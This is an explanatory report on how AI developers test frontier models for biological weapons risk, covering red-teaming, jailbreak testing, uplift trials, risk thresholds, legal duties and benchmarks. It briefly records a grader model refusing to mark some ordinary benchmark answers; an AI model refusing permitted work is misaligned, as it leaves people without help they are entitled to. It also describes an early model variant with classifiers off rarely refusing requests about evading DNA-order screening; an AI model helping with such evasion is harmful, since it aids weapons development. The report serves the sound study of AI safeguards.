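# Safety testing of frontier AI models for biological research: what is covered, what is left out and why

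## What red-teaming is, and why biology is hard to divide into safe and dangerous

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time, can summarise research in molecular biology, draft a plan for an experiment and suggest why it failed. Their developers sell that ability to drug researchers. They also test how much the models would help someone make a biological weapon, and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies each release. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI released a model for biology and drug development called GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights (the numbers that fix how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and differs only in which questions it answers and who may use it.

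The same model weights can therefore be both a product for pharmaceutical research and the subject of tests for weapons risk. Whether those tests leave out pharmaceutical research depends a good deal on what "testing" and "leaves out" mean.

The practice took its present form in 2023. In a classroom exercise at MIT that drew attention to the question, chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Over the six months to late July 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model through a secure interface without the monitoring that covered the public version. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) only outlines the findings, because the details were sensitive. The model sometimes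 produced expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas, and larger models did so more. Anthropic thought the added danger was small but expected it to become real within two or three years. It published this on 26 July 2023, five days after joining commitments at the White House to "internal and external security testing" against risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". By September 2025, every safety framework from a frontier developer mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

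### One request, four kinds of test

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find what harm a model can help with or how its protections fail. Anthropic's experts did both at once in 2023, measuring what the model knew and learning to "jailbreak" it, that is, to get it to answer despite its protections. It helps to distinguish capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed, from safeguard tests, which measure whether the protections stop harmful help and let legitimate help through. A third measure, uplift, is how much better a person performs with the model than with other sources, such as the internet.

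Suppose a chemist at a detergent company asks a model which changes to an enzyme would keep it working in hotter water. The question is harmless, but it is useful in each kind of test.

In a capability evaluation, the tester switches off the safeguards, gives the model many problems of this sort and scores its answers against laboratory results it has not seen. OpenAI does something similar. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of EUREKA-Bench, an internal set of tasks in which a model devises new methods for predicting properties such as enzyme function and protein stability. OpenAI includes it because open-ended scientific creativity might lead towards dangerous work that is hard to foresee. In these tests, the detergent question is a proxy, and a good answer counts as evidence of a skill that could transfer to such work.

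A safeguard test puts the chemist's question to the version of the model that customers use. If the model declines to answer (a refusal), or a separate screening system (a classifier) blocks the question, the tester records a false positive, because the chemist should have received an answer. If the question is truly harmful, the tester instead records an error when an answer gets through. A red-teamer tests whether somebody could hide a harmful project behind questions that look just like the chemist's.

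An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. One group of chemists uses the internet, another uses the internet and the model, and the researcher compares their work. If both groups do equally well, the uplift is zero, even if the model's answer was impressive. Anthropic has run similar trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. The groups with Claude 4 models did much better. Anthropic calls such written exercises imperfect proxies because they don't test access to materials, persistence or laboratory skills that aren't written down.

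A test's result depends as much on the version of the model as on the question. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model, each with different protections. An early variant with its classifiers off rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

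### Dual use

The detergent enzyme is an easy case, but much of biology is dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this term for capabilities that can serve beneficial or harmful purposes, where the line between the two is not always easy to draw. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against (in practice usually a weakened strain). To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

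Vaccine production and the development of captopril pose slightly different difficulties. The vaccine maker needs the pathogen for as long as production lasts, so much of the practical knowledge of how to keep it alive and multiply it would also serve someone planning harm. With captopril, the hazard came at the start. The venom component and the medicine both lower blood pressure, and one is a poison and the other a treatment largely because of how far and how controllably they do it. A reader who saw only an early question from that project, about which part of the venom acts most strongly, could not tell what the work was for.

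Computational work has the same problem. Chan and colleagues describe a generative model for drug discovery that was designed to keep the predicted toxicity of its candidate molecules low. Researchers reversed the objective, and within hours the program had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Drug companies need a good predictor of toxicity to avoid making toxic drugs, and there is no obvious way to remove the harmful part of that knowledge and keep the rest.

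Some biological capabilities are more worrying than others. Chan and colleagues distinguish between predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein or gene, and producing a viable organism with hazardous properties. A new sequence is not itself a pathogen, and a biological agent would need further traits, such as efficient spread between hosts, to cause harm on a large scale. They want testing to concentrate on capabilities tied to those traits. On this view, the two ends of the range are fairly clear, but the middle, which includes a good deal of professional research, is hard to classify.

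Anthropic has so far restricted requests in that middle range too. As of August 2026, when its model Claude Fable 5 received a request in virology, toxicology or molecular design that Anthropic considered dual-use, it passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. This arrangement is known as fallback. Redesigning an enzyme is molecular design, so the detergent chemist might well have received her answer from Opus 5.

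### Language models, biological tools and agents

Biology research uses two kinds of AI. General language models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude, learn from text of all kinds and answer in words or computer code. Biological AI tools learn from biological data and have narrower uses. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, RFdiffusion designs new proteins to meet a given requirement, and Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, can generate long stretches of genome. These tools are often easy to obtain, and Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries.

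For a long time, the difficulty of using these tools gave some protection against misuse. A user had to know which tool suited the job, prepare the input in the right format, run the tool from a command line and interpret numerical output. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, explains how agents change this. An agent is a language model with planning, memory and the ability to operate other software, so it can choose the tool, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. Chan and colleagues report early cases in which a system called CRISPR-GPT planned gene-editing experiments that junior researchers then carried out successfully, and scripts from an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot that assembled DNA correctly.

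The Frontier Model Forum expects two effects on risk. People with little training may gain capabilities that used to require expertise, and experts may be able to attempt designs that were previously impractical. A language model and a protein-design tool may each look unremarkable when tested separately but be able to do something together that neither could do alone, so the Forum recommends evaluating them in combination.

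### The risk thresholds

Test results matter to a developer mainly when they show that a model has crossed a threshold that triggers safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two, one for non-novel weapons and one for novel weapons. Anthropic's system cards call these CB-1 and CB-2, according to the third-party summary *CB Threat Models*.

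| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat; or the model, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
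| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Designing and deploying a novel agent from start to finish, with the model in place of a world-leading specialist; the potential harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |

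OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, since both concern a person with modest training and a weapon that already exists. Critical and CB-2 differ more. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model working without people, while Anthropic's CB-2 is about replacing one of perhaps a few hundred specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. The companies also use different baselines, with OpenAI measuring High against the tools of 2021 and Anthropic measuring CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

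OpenAI's framework requires robust safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development. If a model is Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections, including classifiers and access controls, for models past CB-1, and to extend them to more uses for models past CB-2. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, High in biology and chemistry, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, who doubted that the model belonged at Critical but was not confident that it didn't. The levels may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has separate sets of biological evaluations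 for High and Critical.

All four thresholds describe weapons. OpenAI's wider category is the ability to accelerate and expand access to biological and chemical research, which would include most of what a drug company does. But a model could become an excellent medicinal chemist without that alone putting it over any of the thresholds. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests and treats their results as indicators for the whole category, including chemistry. A capability may therefore fall within a framework's scope and still get little direct testing.

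### Five meanings of "left out of testing"

The claim that a company leaves biological research out of its testing can mean any of the following, and evidence for one meaning is rarely evidence for another.

1. Nobody has ever tested it. This is the plain sense and the hardest to establish from outside, because a developer may run tests that it does not publish. Agents working with biological tools are a plausible place to look. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed robust methods for evaluating the two together as future work, which points to immature methods across the field and does not prove that any particular developer ran no such test.

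2. The developer has tested it, but only in-house. EUREKA-Bench is an example, and so is Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of both as internal and exploratory. Bio-Probe rests on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Keeping them private makes it less likely that the model has already seen the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

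3. Testers have examined weapons tasks but not research workflows. Anthropic's trial of weapon-acquisition plans reveals little about how well Claude would run a drug-discovery project from target to candidate molecule. A developer may well measure research skill elsewhere, as a selling point. OpenAI scored GPT-Rosalind-6 on medicinal chemistry and genomic analysis, Infobae reported, and those scores describe how useful the product is to scientists. They do not by themselves show what the same skill would be worth to an attacker.

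4. The developer assumes the answer from an earlier model's results. Sometimes this is reasonable. Two models with identical weights should have much the same underlying ability, though not the same protections: on one test of biological risk knowledge GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, a difference that OpenAI could find only by testing both. A related shortcut is to keep the old results and change the yardstick. Anthropic (2026) revised its definition of CB-2 in May 2026. It called the change a clarification and said that its past arguments for why models fell short of the old threshold would also hold for the new one, in a passage of a system card that ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces. That may be right, but it is a judgement about old evidence and not a new measurement.

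5. The developer blocks the use instead of testing it. From a biologist's chair this looks much like neglect, and Claude Fable 5 seems at first to be a clear case, because Anthropic deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. Yet Anthropic says that its own capability assessments had shown that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and it cites that danger as a reason for strong safeguards. Fable 5 is therefore an example of biology blocked from use, but not of biology left untested. To show that blocking had replaced testing, a critic would need evidence that the developer never measured the blocked capability at all.

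## How a company decides which biological risks to test

A company cannot test a model for every way biology might do harm, so it starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would use and what they would have to do to get it. The company then derives a set of tests from that description and decides, with varying precision, which results would require it to add safeguards. Because each choice narrows the next, a company can leave much of biological research out of its tests without deciding to.

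A researcher at a drug company might ask a model which changes to an antibody's sequence would make it bind more tightly to a protein on tumour cells. The request seems harmless. Whether a safety test should cover the skill it requires depends on what the AI company assumes about other people who might use the model.

### The actor

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern novices. Anthropic said in 2025 that its evaluations concentrated on non-experts, partly because of what biodefence specialists had told it, and added that helping non-experts was far from the only way AI could contribute to biological risk.

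The antibody question hardly matters if the actor is a novice. Someone who wants to make a known agent needs reliable instructions and a person to ask when the procedure fails, and has no need to redesign a protein. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, gives similar examples, describing advice that is comparable to a conversation with a specialist, hard for a layperson to find, and good enough for troubleshooting to succeed. A tester working from that description would write questions about procedures and how they go wrong, and would have little reason to ask about antibodies.

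If the actor is a trained scientist, the same question comes into scope. Critical and CB-2 both extend to novel weapons, and improving how a protein works is design work. A tester concerned with such experts would want to know how well the model does this, whatever the protein is for.

OpenAI's thresholds cover novices making known weapons and experts making new ones, but not experts working on known ones. The company places models that give experts a minor uplift, or lower the barriers they face, in the lowest of its three tiers, so no threshold covers a model that helps a trained virologist work faster on a known agent. This gap may matter less than it seems, because a model that helped experts a great deal would probably help novices too, and so would cross the High threshold. But this argument is weaker for skills only experts can use, such as protein engineering.

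Coverage of state programmes is less clear. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers both state and non-state actors and distinguishes high from low skill. The well-funded team in Anthropic's CB-2 falls well short of a national weapons programme. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it names weapons development as one of the fields where that would be dangerous. But its evaluations under this threshold currently cover only research on AI itself, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit the models' strengths. A model that sped up the work of a large state laboratory would therefore fall under the written policy, but the current tests for that threshold would not cover that work.

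Choosing the actor also leaves open how many such people the model would have to help to reach a risk threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the High threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. The difference matters a lot for test design because a trial with a few dozen participants can detect a large average improvement but will almost certainly miss help that lets only one novice in ten thousand succeed. Benchmarks have a related weakness. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) complain that existing question sets don't account for how capable the adversary is, although an answer that is useless to a beginner may be what a specialist was missing.

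### The harm

After choosing which kind of attacker to consider, the company decides which harms it most wants to prevent. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, which is mainly about specialised models trained on biological data, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for starting with pandemics and comparable outbreaks in animals and plants. They argue this largely because testing a model for its part in every possible accident or misuse, however limited, would take enormous effort. They give lower priority to toxins and to pathogens that do not spread between hosts, because the damage these do is self-limiting, even if it is large. They acknowledge that ordinary biosafety instead gives more attention to small, common accidents.

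Anthropic gives a similar reason for prioritising biological weapons over others, which is that a virus can spread far beyond its first target. The company adds that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised reagent kits and easily available equipment have weakened some of the material obstacles that unintentionally protected the public.

Chemical and nuclear risks are a lower priority for testing than biological ones, for different reasons. OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because it expects the worst biological cases to be more severe. Nuclear and radiological risks are hard to test because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and OpenAI says that the subject "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

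Companies also differ in the scale of harm they count. OpenAI's legal definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic's CB-2 covers events on the scale of COVID-19. A new toxin that killed several hundred people would far exceed OpenAI's death threshold but fall far short of CB-2, though a known toxin might still fall under CB-1.

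Binding plays a part in the way many toxins act on the body and in the way viruses enter cells, so the general skill behind the antibody work is relevant to both. A company that cares most about pandemics would test whether the model can apply that skill to the traits that let a pathogen spread, but might not test its use on toxins. A company that gives toxins equal weight would test both, and neither company needs a view on tumour antibodies to make its choice.

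An older approach is to list dangerous pathogens and regulate work on them. Under that approach, the antibody project is out of scope because it involves no pathogen. Pannu and colleagues think lists are a poor basis for testing AI because biologists can now move traits from one organism to another, a new threat may not resemble anything on the list, and a list can make people feel safer than they are. They would instead evaluate capabilities, such as the ability to make a pathogen more transmissible, regardless of the starting organism. Current US policy on risky pathogen research already gives experiments of that kind its highest priority.

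I think they are right about novelty, but their approach is less clear than a list because a capability has no obvious boundary. They partly concede this when they say that lists draw bright lines. If the worry is skill with proteins, for example, a large share of pharmaceutical research becomes relevant evidence.

That is a reason to test more of it, but not necessarily to restrict more of it. The paper asks evaluators "to use a scalpel rather than an ax".

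### The steps, and where a model could help

An attack takes several steps, and a model may help with some and not others. The Frontier Model Forum has published a taxonomy of biological evaluations that divides the creation of a threat into six:

- ideation, where someone generates or assesses ideas for a weapon
- design of a new or enhanced agent
- acquisition of materials and equipment
- build, which covers producing the agent and preparing it for use
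- release
- amplification, for instance through a campaign of deception that makes an attack more disruptive without changing its physical effects

All six belong to what the Forum calls hazardous biological knowledge, one of its four domains of evaluation. The others are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning (reading the literature, interpreting a graph, working through a research problem) and automated processes. Tests of automated processes check whether the model can carry out a step itself, not just explain it.

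The antibody question could fit at least three of these domains. It tests scientific reasoning when posed as a research problem, and it belongs to the design step when the protein is hazardous. If an agent runs the design software and sends the result to an automated laboratory, the test falls under automated processes. The underlying skill is much the same in each case, so a company that treats only hazardous knowledge as a safety matter may have measured the skill elsewhere without counting it as evidence of risk.

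Ackerman and colleagues point out that important parts of the path to an attack are not strictly biological, and that separate benchmark questions tend to miss the links between parts. A model might do well on every step in isolation and still be unable to carry out a whole project. It might also be most useful in connecting the steps, which these questions don't test.

Thresholds that cover a whole project, such as CB-2, which runs from design to deployment, raise a related difficulty. On a plain reading, a model could be outstanding at designing proteins and remain below CB-2 because it was weak at the later stages. Its antibody skill would then be in scope for testing, but no score on that skill alone could show whether the model had reached CB-2.

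Whether a model could help with laboratory work is partly an empirical question. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. If every novice fails without it, good written advice makes little difference, and testers can reasonably concentrate on other steps. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small pilot in which some participants carried out basic laboratory protocols with Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without it. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many suppose. The pilot is weak evidence because it had only eight participants and used easy protocols, but it does weigh against leaving laboratory work out of the tests on the assumption that novices will fail anyway.

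### The tests that stand for the steps

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three testing methods. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, and they make models easy to compare. Red-team exercises are less predictable and can turn up risks that nobody had written a question about. The third method is the controlled study, such as an uplift trial.

A proposal known as "benchmark early, red team often" combines open benchmarks with private questioning by experts, according to what each costs. Open benchmarks are cheap enough to run throughout a model's development, but their scores are a rough guide because the questions have to leave out sensitive details. Experts who question a model in private can include those details, but this is much more expensive. Developers would therefore run the benchmarks frequently and send high-scoring models to the experts,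 provided research shows that the two kinds of results agree reasonably well.

OpenAI starts with evaluations it can run at scale, then checks the results through expert red-teaming, consultations and more expensive outside evaluations. Meta starts chemical and biological red-teaming once a model reaches certain levels of performance in relevant capabilities. Testing in stages saves money, but it depends on the initial tests measuring the right capabilities. If no benchmark includes protein binding, a sudden improvement in that skill gives the company no reason to bring in experts.

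Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* shows what such a first round can contain. Its scorecard for chemical and biological risk includes the model's scores of 51.9 on VCT, SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, and 90.3 on the biology part of WMDP, a public benchmark. These tests make sense if the worry is that someone needs help with a virus in a laboratory, but a virology troubleshooting score is little evidence of whether the model can improve an antibody.

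Ackerman and colleagues describe two further ways a test can differ from the step it represents. Most benchmarks record whether an answer is right, but not whether the person could have found it just as easily with a search engine. Many also replace dangerous pathogens with harmless relatives or other substitutes, to avoid spreading dangerous information. Testing with a substitute may overstate or understate what a model knows about the real pathogen. For example, there is less public material on laboratory work with the plague bacterium than with *E. coli*, but far more on its history as a weapon, so a model's knowledge of one may not reliably indicate its knowledge of the other.

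A stand-in problem can also bring harmless research into the scope of testing. The antibody question would fit in OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, even though the tester isn't concerned about antibodies. The weakness of this approach is that it draws conclusions about the dangerous problem from results on the benign one, and that inference needs its own justification.

### The result that triggers safeguards

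A company has to decide what a test score means before acting on it. OpenAI sets some thresholds in advance, but whether a model passes them can depend on how OpenAI counts refusals. Infobae reported that GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for drug research, scored 78.3% on a test of biological risk knowledge when OpenAI took the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals. The indicative threshold for High is 80%. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as correct, because safety training may be hiding knowledge the model has. That score was 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the High thresholds on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

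Counting refusals this way is the cautious choice, and it suits a threshold based on underlying ability. But the same answers could fall above or below the threshold depending on the counting method, which few readers of a headline figure would know about.

OpenAI and Anthropic both take precautions without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI regards some tests as useful for ruling out a capability, although a high score on them does not establish that the model has it. When it has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it. It also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. Anthropic likewise added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic scientific training.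 This caution applies only to the risks a company has chosen to test.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a critical capability level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely. If the model is still far from the critical level, the company's response may include moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, but outsiders would find it difficult to distinguish from relaxing the standard.

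Whether a biological risk is tested also depends on a company's rules for later versions of a model. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and if the change could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. It judges this partly from general benchmarks, where a version that had improved mainly at protein design might not stand out. Meta comes closer to covering this case. It intends to publish a new report when a change materially increases a model's abilities in a relevant domain, and gives added tools for biological analysis as an example.

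### How the company frameworks compare

The idea of publishing this kind of safety policy comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to 2023 and reports that twelve developers have since published such a policy. The table compares four of them on the choices most relevant to biology.

| Company | Actor | Biological threshold | Tests set in advance | Outside involvement |
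|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novice, expert, or a model working without people | Known threats for novices; novel threats for experts; full automation | Evaluations with preset indicative scores, followed by an overall judgement | Optional |
| Anthropic | Person or group with basic training; well-resourced team | Known weapons; novel weapons | None named in advance; the company has to argue its case | As appropriate for evaluations; review of risk reports compulsory in limited cases |
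| Google DeepMind | Threat actors using a deployed or stolen model | A critical level for severe harm and a lower, tracked level for significant risk | "Early warning" evaluations based on threat scenarios | As needed |
| Meta | State and non-state, high and low skill | Substantial contribution to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | No fixed set | When appropriate |

The four companies differ more over the actor than over the tests, which they all leave largely to their own later judgement. They have a case for this, since a benchmark fixed in a policy two years ago might well be useless by now. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and Meta points out that new evaluations keep appearing as models improve. The drawback is that an outsider can't use the policy to predict whether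 a company will test a skill such as protein binding, or complain afterwards that it broke a promise by not doing so.

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares oversight with the company's board, can also ask for one. Crossing the CB-2 threshold would not by itself make a review compulsory. Anthropic hopes to make external review routine, and companies often invite outside testers voluntarily.

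*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria, adapted mostly from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. On the criterion of having an executive responsible for risk, the median score was zero, and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, was one of three companies that got 25%.

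Their most relevant finding for biology is that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already identified, because their policies start from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If ordinary pharmaceutical work produced a danger that matched none of the existing scenarios, little in these policies would oblige anyone to look for it. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, though, and a company may do more than it promises. Several policies have also changed since. Meta's second version, for example, describes workshops to identify new scenarios and design tests for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links OpenAI's current rewrite to a model that came near the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

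### What the law requires

These documents have begun to have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and must then give the AI Office a framework that meets certain risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their approach. Stelling and colleagues summarise both sets of rules and mention no list of biological tests in either.

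OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both, so it indicates what a company thinks the law requires. The framework treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four categories and defines three tiers for it. In it, OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" based on its own threat modelling, but names no biological benchmark and says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said its voluntary Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. If OpenAI's reading of the law is correct, a developer must address biological risk but can largely decide which actors, steps and tests to cover.

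California can likewise fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives the public a document to hold the developer to, but it may also encourage vague commitments, because a company that promises only appropriate evaluations has much less to violate than one that commits to a specific protein-design test.

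New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. Their effect on the scope of biological testing will depend on what regulators and auditors can question. If an audit only checks whether a company followed its own framework, the company will keep choosing the tests. An auditor who can challenge the threat model could ask why nobody had measured a particular skill.

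Developers of specialised tools may be exempt even from these duties. The EU's rules exclude models used solely for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues note, so they could cover a general chatbot but not a protein-design program that only laboratories use. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations, but the incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025. If our drug researcher asked a general model and a specialised tool the same question about her antibody, only the general model's developer would have had to publish an account of how it manages the risk.

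## What biological capability tests measure

A company's risk thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help, but most of its tests measure something easier to observe, such as whether the model can answer a question or finish a task on a computer. A model's test performance can differ from how much it helps a person. A recent OpenAI model scored almost three times as high as PhD-level experts on a test of practical virology. In a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, novices with AI completed the core work slightly less often than novices with only the internet.

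### Knowledge questions

In a knowledge test, the model answers questions that have agreed answers, and its score is the share it gets right. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains difficult questions from virology research and laboratory work, some with images. SecureBio reports that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers off, scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio also tested the variant on VCT-v2, a revision that leaves less room for shortcuts to the right answer, and it again scored about 61%. A model that relied heavily on such shortcuts should have scored noticeably lower.

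Question format affects what these percentages mean. For example, OpenAI uses virology questions from SecureBio in a multi-select form, where several options may be correct. Suppose each question lists five statements and a test-taker must judge all five correctly to earn the mark. An expert who is right about each statement 75% of the time will score about 24%, and someone who is right 90% of the time will score about 59%. A low expert score on such a test therefore doesn't mean that experts know little virology, and a model can far outscore them while being only somewhat more reliable on each statement.

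Results also vary between fields. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on SecureBio's test of human pathogens, but its scores fell on the molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found a clearer advance in the previous summer's model, which outscored every model tested before it on three of four knowledge benchmarks. Molecular biology is probably more relevant to a drug researcher than virology, and the VCT score alone would not have shown the decline.

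OpenAI built a multiple-choice test of biorisk knowledge with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes questions on all five stages of creating a biological threat. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down the relevant papers' authors or know people in the field, while others require experience of the procedure itself.

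The multiple-choice test that OpenAI describes as a test of tacit knowledge measures whether a model has picked up facts that practitioners rarely write down. The description is slightly odd, because know-how is no longer tacit in the usual sense once it has been written as a multiple-choice option. The test can't measure steadiness of hand or the ability to see that a cell culture looks wrong.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how difficult such tests are. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent system cards with a reporting standard called STREAM. All the reports were weak on examples of test material and on elicitation conditions, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Developers have good reason to keep some biological questions secret, but much less reason to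 withhold the elicitation conditions.

### Protocol troubleshooting

In a troubleshooting test, the model gets a protocol (the written procedure for an experiment) that contains a mistake, along with a description of the failed result, and has to suggest a fix.

OpenAI uses two tests of this kind. For the easier one, it rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse, so that the model has to write a short answer. The protocols are common and published, and the errors in them are serious. The other test, TroubleshootingBench, uses protocols that are not available online. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had used themselves, and had to change at least several steps of any they had adapted from a publication. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, introducing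 subtle or realistic errors such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample. After independent experts reviewed the material, OpenAI had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

These tests measure skills close to those a laboratory assistant at a drug company would want from a chatbot, since a contaminated sample or a badly timed step can ruin any experiment. A high score therefore shows that the model can diagnose problems in experiments, including those a malicious user might attempt, but it is not specific evidence about weapons.

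The test also makes the task easier for the model because a scientist with a PhD has written the question, decided which details matter and described the failure accurately. A beginner may not know which step went wrong, or may not mention that step because it seemed unimportant.

Written answers are harder to mark than multiple choice, and testers often have another model mark them. In a run of *LABBench2*, a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked GPT-5.2's answers to the protocol questions, and GPT-5.2 got a little over 40% right. Claude sometimes refused to grade an answer during the run. The testers excluded those answers instead of counting them as wrong, so the score for one set of literature questions is based on 159 of its 168 questions.

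### Molecular design

The antibody researcher from the previous section wanted to know which changes to a protein would make it bind more tightly to its target. OpenAI has tested a similar skill with unpublished laboratory results covering 43 target proteins and 492 binding sites on them.

In each problem, the model gets five candidate proteins designed to bind to the same site. Their sequences are very similar, and AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence that all five will bind, but only one does. The model has the predicted structures, a computer and a browser, but isn't told how many of the five bind. Choosing one candidate at random would succeed 20% of the time. Since AlphaFold's confidence doesn't help in choosing between them, a good score suggests that the model adds something to the standard tool.

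OpenAI hypothesizes that a 50% success rate is the level that should cause concern, because errors compound in a long project. If a project needs three such choices in a row, a 20% success rate on each gives less than a 1% chance of getting all three right, while a 50% rate gives 12.5%. This argument is most convincing when experiments are slow or expensive, because a laboratory that can easily make and test all five candidates will find the one that works without the model's help.

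OpenAI calls the working proteins "gain of function" variants, meaning only that they bind. In debates about pathogen research, the phrase usually means making a pathogen more dangerous. The data could just as well have come from a search for medicines, and the test doesn't measure whether the model would know which proteins to target to cause harm.

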